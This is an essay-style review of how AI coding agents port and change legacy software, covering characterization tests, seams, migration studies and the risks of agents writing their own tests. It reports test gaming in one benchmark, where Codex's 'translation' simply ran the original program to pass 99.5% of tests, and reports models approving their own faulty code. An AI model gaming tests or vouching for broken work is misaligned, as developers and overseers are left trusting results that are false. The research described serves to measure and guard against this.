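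A reference implementation with a full test suite is the best check of this kind so far. The next best is a set of tests written by a person who knows what the program should do, and an evaluator agent is a weaker substitute. Dividing the work among several agents is more a way to save time than a requirement.

The check also affects how much extra spending on agents helps. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, argues that agents can usually either do a task for less than a person would cost or not do it at all, so the benefit of spending more on them falls off steeply. A long list of failing tests delays that drop, because it gives the agent specific faults to repair as it keeps working. If no tests fail, or there are no tests, the agent can spend the extra time polishing something that was wrong from the start.

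Even the modest version of the claim would be weaker if unsupervised agents built a large program with no close predecessor and outsiders then tested it. The compiler, Cursor's browser, the music program and Greenblatt's two projects don't qualify, because each closely resembles software people had already written.

The length of task that agents can handle depends on how reliably they must succeed. Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026, agents would succeed half the time on easily checked tasks that would take a person years or even decades. For a 90% chance of success, the tasks would have to be closer to hours or days than to months.

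## Legacy systems without tests or clear boundaries

Many of the programs that organisations most want to change are legacy systems, old software that people still use but have only partly tested, documented or understood. These programs have no independent check that could turn the work of changing them into a list of small failures to fix.

*Working Effectively with Legacy Code* (Feathers, 2004), the source of much of programmers' vocabulary for this problem, defines legacy code as code without tests. *Legacy code with really good tests is still legacy code* disagrees, citing Rhino Mocks, a library that had nearly 1,000 tests but that nobody had changed for about ten years. A program can still have its tests after everyone who understood it has left. Bun's Zig code had a full test suite and still had its creator, so the port is poor evidence about systems that have neither.

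### What is missing

Suppose the library also hires out meeting rooms, and a twenty-year-old program works out the price in cents:

```python
def room_price(hours, group_id):
    price = hours * read_setting("hourly_rate")
    if group_id < 2000:
        price = price * 9 // 10
    return price
```

`read_setting` looks up the hourly rate, currently 1,500, in the live database. Groups numbered below 2000 get 10% off. This discount is undocumented, and the person who added it has retired.

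The staff have nothing to check the program against, so they run it to find out what a group owes and believe the answer. The reason for the discount isn't written down, though someone may still remember it. The discount could be a lifelong promise to the groups that helped pay for the building, or a promotion that should have ended in 2009. Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026) describes the same loss of knowledge in systems written in COBOL, an old business programming language. Their developers have retired, and the documentation hasn't kept up with decades of changes.

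Other people may depend on the discount by accident. For example, the finance office might count charities for its annual report by looking for bills below the full rate. The report's code doesn't mention the discount, but removing the discount would make the report wrong. freeCodeCamp's *characterization tests before refactoring legacy code* describes this as one of the most common risks in modernising old software. The new code may look correct and still break something because the old code did something nobody knew about.

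Some of the program's behaviour depends on data stored outside its code. For example, changing one row in the database changes every price. Two programs that never call each other can also affect each other through a shared file or table, and Anthropic warns that tools that analyse code without running it miss such links.

The function also cannot run alone, because even a test of one price needs the database. In *The Seam Model*, a chapter of the same book, Feathers remarks that existing code is usually poorly suited to testing, whatever the language.

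### Running the old program, or only reading it

If someone can run the old program safely, it can serve as a reference implementation for its replacement. To compare the two, they need a copy of the database that they can reset before each run, stand-ins for outside services such as card payments, and a fixed date. Otherwise the outputs may differ for reasons unrelated to the code. They also have to compare database changes and outgoing messages as well as the price that the function returns, since a booking may add a row to a table and send an email to the caretaker.

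Sometimes nobody can run a legacy program safely because, for example, it controls a pump or sends real payments through a service that has no test version. The team then has to rely on the source code and whatever logs exist. Logs cover only situations that have already happened, so a million bookings from June provide no evidence about a rule that applies only in January. Logs also often leave out what was in the database at the time, and nobody can reproduce the result without that data.

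### Seams and characterization tests

Feathers's method for changing such code is to find a seam, write characterization tests and only then make the change.

TDD MOOC's *Legacy code* defines a seam as a place where a programmer can alter what the program does without editing the code there. *Notes from Working Effectively with Legacy Code by Michael Feathers* describes several kinds. A programmer can pass a function a substitute object, link the program to a different version of a library, or have the compiler include different code during testing. In `room_price`, the call to `read_setting` is a seam because a test can replace the database lookup without changing the pricing code.

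A characterization test records what existing code does now, right or wrong, so that people notice when it changes. The blog post *empirical characterization testing* (2025) quotes Feathers's recipe, which starts with an expected value that the programmer knows is wrong:

```python
def test_two_hours_for_group_1200(monkeypatch):
    monkeypatch.setattr(billing, "read_setting", lambda name: 1500)
    assert billing.room_price(2, 1200) == 0
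```

The second line replaces the database lookup with a stand-in that always returns 1,500. The test fails and reports that the price was 2,700, so the programmer changes the 0 to 2,700 and moves on to another input.

The deliberate failure shows that the test checks something. The post warns that a programmer might still weaken the test by mistake when changing it to pass, and says it is sometimes preferable to start with the right value and then break the code on purpose. Here, this manual form of mutation testing could mean changing the 9 to an 8, confirming that the test fails, and changing it back.

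Suppose an agent tidying up the billing code removes the discount because it looks like a leftover. The price becomes 3,000 and the test fails, so the agent learns that it has changed the code's behavior. A test with group 3500 would have missed this, because that group pays the full rate either way. An agent can help choose test cases by reading the code, seeing the number 2000 and picking a group on each side of it. If the discount were in a database table instead, the code would not show that number.

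### What the test can't settle

The program charges 2,700, but that may not be the correct price. The discount may be a promise that the test protects, or it may come from a promotion that should have ended in 2009, in which case the test protects a bug and will fail when somebody corrects the price. The code and the test are identical in both cases, so an agent can't tell which is true by analyzing them. Someone has to find an old letter that explains the discount or decide what the program should charge.

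Feathers accepts this. In a passage quoted in *quote characterization tests* (2016), he argues that in nearly every legacy system, what the system does matters more than what it was supposed to do. This makes sense when people have built their work around the current behaviour, as when the finance office's report depends on the discount even if the discount was a mistake.

The risk in an unsupervised run comes later, when an agent finds the assertion `== 2700` among thousands of tests and treats it as a requirement. A simple precaution is to keep characterization tests in their own folder, marked as unconfirmed, and have the agent report any that conflict with its task. A person can then decide whether the code or the test is wrong.

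### Agents as translators in early 2026

*RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents could translate whole programs into another programming language, using 21 open-source projects of 14 to 211,000 lines. Agents could read all of the original code but not the 11,616 tests used to judge the result. The average pass rate was 91.3% on projects under 10,000 lines, 66.9% on those with 10,000 to 50,000, and 15.3% on those over 50,000.

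These figures are out of date, since the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and a few months later agents ported more than half a million lines of Bun. The way the agents failed is still useful to know. They could work for four hours, but the average session lasted 16 to 39 minutes, depending on the agent. One agent wrote 773 lines to replace a 162,000-line program. In another translation, a single counting error made 96% of the tests fail, so a low score didn't always mean that most of the work remained.

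Agents could also cheat by using the original program. In an early trial without a rule against shortcuts, Codex passed 99.5% of the tests across ten projects, but in five of them its "translation" ran the old program. MirrorCode prevents this by scoring the agent's code without the original program available.

The benchmark included only projects with substantial test suites and interfaces that work the same way in any language. It therefore tests translation under good conditions, and most legacy systems are harder to translate.

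### An old business system without a test suite to guide the agent

Better evidence comes from *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, 2026). The researchers used a shopping mall management system that has been in use for over twenty years and has more than 200 clients. It's written in Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft discontinued in 2008. They chose 12 features from two parts of the system that together have more than 500,000 lines of code, and had Claude Code, running on Opus 4.6, move each one to C#.

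For each feature, the agent got the old source code, a template for the new project and written instructions, then worked without human feedback. Alves, who maintains the old system, then ran both versions, compared what they stored in the database, and checked 160 business rules by hand. The new code reproduced 70% of the 331 rules and database operations.

| Complexity of the feature | Features | Database operations reproduced | Business rules reproduced | Average time |
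|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 100% | 83% | 2 min 48 s |
| Medium | 4 | 77% | 85% | 6 min 42 s |
| High | 2 | 51% | 42% | 7 min 38 s |

Of the 100 failures, 94 were omissions and 6 were faulty implementations. The agent left out 42 items in neighbouring parts of the feature, such as data imports and reports, even though it had their code.

In the old system, saving a purchase request could send an email to the people who had to approve it, and the request stayed pending until they did. The new version omitted this approval step, saving every request as open and notifying nobody. A test that only checked whether the request appeared in the database would have passed.

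The agent did best when the rules were in one place. It reproduced 92 to 95% of the rules in the three medium features that kept them in well-defined classes, but only 50% in the fourth, where many of the rules were in the code behind the input forms. Even in the simple feature for managing brands, the agent missed a filter for invalid records because the filter was in the form. Another rule it missed depended on a global variable that the program loaded from the database at startup.

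This supports the idea that clear boundaries help agents. The outcome measured was behaviour, whereas the minimal-pair study mostly found savings in tokens. But four features are a tiny sample, and they also differed in what they did.

The short running times suggest that some of the failures were avoidable. The agent spent just over five minutes on the largest feature, almost 12,000 lines, and reproduced 44% of it. A harness that compared the two databases and sent the agent back to fix the differences might have recovered much of the rest. A newer model would probably also do better.

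A second engineer agreed with Alves on 149 of the 160 rules, so the grading seems sound. The study is independent of the agent's maker, although Alves works for the company where it took place. Such evidence is rare. *AgentModernize* (2026) points out that the makers of established industry tools for moving COBOL to Java publish no figures on whether the translated system behaves like the original, and that a system can compile and run without doing so.

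### COBOL as its own reference

American Express has tried the kind of comparison that the mall agent lacked. In *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*, Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe how they check translations from COBOL to Java:

1. An ordinary program, not an AI model, translates the COBOL into Java.
2. Another tool prepares a copy of the COBOL that runs on a normal computer, with stand-ins for the files, databases and other programs it uses.
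3. Six search methods try different inputs and different responses from the stand-ins, to reach as many branches of the code as possible.
4. When the search stops making progress, an agent proposes a way into the code it hasn't reached, such as forcing a stand-in to return a particular value. The tools make the same change to both versions.
5. The tools run both versions and compare which sections ran, which outside operations they performed and in what order, and the final values. They keep the change only if it reaches new code and the two versions agree.

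When the versions behave differently, the agent can also repair the translator. The old program's behaviour determines whether the agent's proposed changes are kept.

The largest of the three programs tested had 4,114 lines and resembled one in production. Searching alone reached 110 of its 142 sections, and the agent's changes made another 25 reachable. The tests eventually covered 397 of 432 branches, and the Java version matched the COBOL version in all 166 test cases. No one intervened during this process. On a public program of 924 lines, coverage reached only 74%, and a person had to intervene when the agent failed to apply something it had learned earlier.

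The agent kept repairing differences until none remained, so the perfect match doesn't show how often the first translation was right. The untested branches are also a concern. Reaching them would take an exact sequence of responses from several files and the database, and rare combinations like these are a likely place for forgotten rules.

Tests that use stand-ins can also miss faults. If a stand-in returns dates in a different format from the real database, both versions can agree in every test and the Java can still fail in use. Ferenczi and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison could miss differences in rounding or error handling as well.

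A match also preserves what they call "broken-as-usual" behaviour, which never met the original requirements but has become part of the system. They plan to reproduce all of it first and improve the new code later.

### Anthropic's modernization workflow

Anthropic recommends a similar comparison in its guide to large migrations. Before translation begins, the team needs a judge that can run against both the original program and the translation. Claude sorts the existing tests into those that use the program from outside and those that depend on its internal code, then rewrites the first group to work with either version. The judge must pass the original and fail a deliberately broken copy.

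Anthropic cites Mike Krieger's port of an internal Python tool to 165,000 lines of TypeScript as an example for teams without tests. Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic scenarios on both versions and compared the results, and agents fixed the differences until all seven matched. Claude then wrote its own tests of the whole program and ran them over four nights, which uncovered small faults that the scenarios had missed. This is Anthropic's own account, and the tool's team was still working on it, so it was not a neglected system.

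Anthropic has since packaged much of this as an add-on for Claude Code. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes it from a user's perspective. Claude maps the code's dependencies and extracts its behaviour as rules, each with a reference to the source. The user approves a plan before Claude writes the new version. Claude then runs both versions on the same inputs, invents more unusual cases, and plants faults to see whether the tests detect them. The result is a verdict of PROVEN, PARTLY PROVEN or NOT PROVEN, and a PARTLY PROVEN verdict includes a list of what is missing.

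Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, suggests the assessment could be useful even without a rewrite, such as when a researcher leaves and nobody else knows the software. The references make it practical for a person to check the extracted rules. The word PROVEN is too strong, though, because it covers only the inputs used in the comparison.

Somebody would also have to notice the room discount when reviewing the plan. A reviewer could easily approve a rule such as "groups below 2000 pay 10% less", with a reference to line 3, without asking why. Anthropic's article on COBOL also leaves that judgement to people, with the team deciding whether the tests are sufficient and which business situations need an expert to check by hand.

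### Which parts to leave to an agent

Most work on old systems consists of smaller changes, not complete rewrites. For these, Osmani (2026), in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, suggests dividing the code into three zones:

| Zone | Typical code | What an agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Good tests, current conventions, well isolated | Work in a tight loop by itself |
| Yellow | Mixed quality | Change code after writing characterization tests |
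| Red | Logins, permissions, billing, payroll, or code that few people understand | Work only with a person at every step |

A person draws the map. A yellow area turns green only when it has characterization tests and its owner has reviewed the agent's first changes. The room-hire function is only five lines long, but it is red because it handles billing.

Osmani argues that an agent's freedom should depend on how much damage a change could do, how easily someone would notice, and how easily they could undo it. The model's confidence is a poor guide. This advice is based on experience rather than measurement, but it fits the mall study, where the agent submitted less than half of the largest feature.

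He also recommends writing down only what an agent can't work out from the code, such as the history behind an odd rule. For riskier areas, an agent should first explore without editing anything, then leave a short memo, with evidence, on what calls the code, who owns it and what remains unclear, so that the next agent doesn't have to repeat the research. In the room-hire case, the most valuable line in that memo would be the open question about group 2000.

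### Agents building their own safety net

Agents can write missing tests before they change any code, so on an optimistic view the lack of tests no longer matters much. In its guide, Anthropic advises teams that have no way to check the agents' work to have Claude build one, since the original code is the ground truth either way. The obvious objection is that the agents would then be checking themselves.

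How serious this is depends on where the tests' expected answers come from. An agent can use the old program as a reference implementation by running `room_price` and recording its result, 2,700, as the expected answer. If the agent then misunderstands the discount and writes a new version that charges 3,000, the test will fail.

An agent that only reads the old code and predicts what it does has no such protection. *Articulate but Wrong* (Reddy, Lolla and Sanku, 2026) tested 11 models on converting 60 short functions from Python 2 to Python 3. In 20 of the functions, an obvious conversion changes the result. For example, dividing 5 by 2 gives 2 in Python 2 but 2.5 in Python 3. The models changed the behaviour in 262 of 660 attempts at these 20 functions.

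Reddy and colleagues then showed each model the old function and its own new version, without mentioning who had written it, and asked whether they behaved the same. The models approved 83 of the 262 faulty conversions, or 31.7%. Several models approved none of their own faulty conversions, and one approved all of its own. In some reviews, the model correctly explained that the two versions of Python divide differently, then concluded that the function's behavior had not changed. Most of these models are old or small, and current ones may review better. Still, running the old function once with 5 and 2 would have exposed the mistake.

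Recording the old program's answers leads to a different problem when the code is wrong. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, inserted faults into 145 real changes to three large Python projects and kept only those that the existing tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote regression tests without seeing the correct code:

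| Generated test | Faulty code | Correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforces the fault | passes | fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Reveals the fault | fails | passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Can't tell the difference | passes | passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Doesn't work | fails | fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In one case, the fault made an ordinary call to SciPy raise an error, and the generated test required that error. Tests that enforced a fault were between 3.5 and 6.5 times as common as tests that revealed one. In practice the ratio would be higher, because test generators usually discard any test that fails on the current code, including those that fail because of a bug.

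Between 83% and 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still enforced their faults at the end of the project histories studied. That's unsurprising, since a test keeps passing as long as nobody changes the code it covers. More worrying, the developers' own tests later caught only 6 to 36% of these faults. A small, older model wrote the fault-enforcing tests and nobody reviewed them, so a careful team should do better.

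A test that enforces an old fault is correct when the goal is a faithful translation. It causes harm when people want to fix the behaviour or mistake the test for evidence that somebody approved it. The objection about self-checking is therefore weak when an agent can run the program and has to preserve what it does, but strong when the agent has to decide what the program should do.

One remedy for the second situation is to hide the code from the model that writes the expected results. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) cites evidence that models shown faulty code tend to base expected results on what the code actually does, so it gave its model only a description of the task. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) tried hiding the code with ten real bugs and five models. The models' expected results matched the requirements more closely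 than they matched the program's behaviour.

The researchers had to write those requirements themselves, and a legacy system lacks them. If the librarian states that every group pays the full rate, a model that hasn't seen the code will predict 3,000 cents for group 1200, and the conflict with 2,700 will reveal the discount. But the librarian may not know about the promise from twenty years ago, so someone should ask about the conflict rather than let the agent fix it.

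### Adding the missing boundaries

Boundaries are harder to add than tests because creating a seam usually means editing code before any tests protect it, and code without seams is hard to test. Feathers suggests choosing small pieces and counting the values that pass in and out of each one. `room_price` takes two values and returns one, so its count is 3, and moving it would be fairly safe if it had no other effects. Starting with a function that takes fifteen values would be riskier.

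The most ambitious example of an agent adding a boundary before changing behaviour is in *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026). Abenhaïm used an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol to change a program of more than 700,000 lines so that closing a window no longer stopped the AI request running inside it. The agent first moved the relevant code into a separate module without changing what users saw. It then wrote a specification for the new behaviour, checked it against the existing code 14 times, implemented it and compared the result with the specification 17 times. This second stage changed 189 files, and Abenhaïm didn't review the code.

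No test or older program defined the new behaviour, so the specification had to serve as the standard for correctness. Abenhaïm reports no bugs in about thirty later sessions, but also sells the agent. The case was also much easier than working on an inherited system that nobody understands, because Abenhaïm wrote the program and a large existing test suite checked the old behaviour.

The fifth of the 17 checks led to only 2 corrections, but later checks led to another 62, including 10 from the fifteenth. Finding so few corrections in one check would have been a bad reason to end the run, even though some of the later corrections may have repaired damage from earlier ones.

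None of these studies had agents add both tests and boundaries to an untested system and then measured whether later unsupervised changes broke fewer things. The mall system would be a good place to test this. One group of agents could change the system as it is, while another first moved the rules out of the forms and recorded what each feature writes to the database. The engineers who maintain the system could then judge both groups on changes that neither had seen before.
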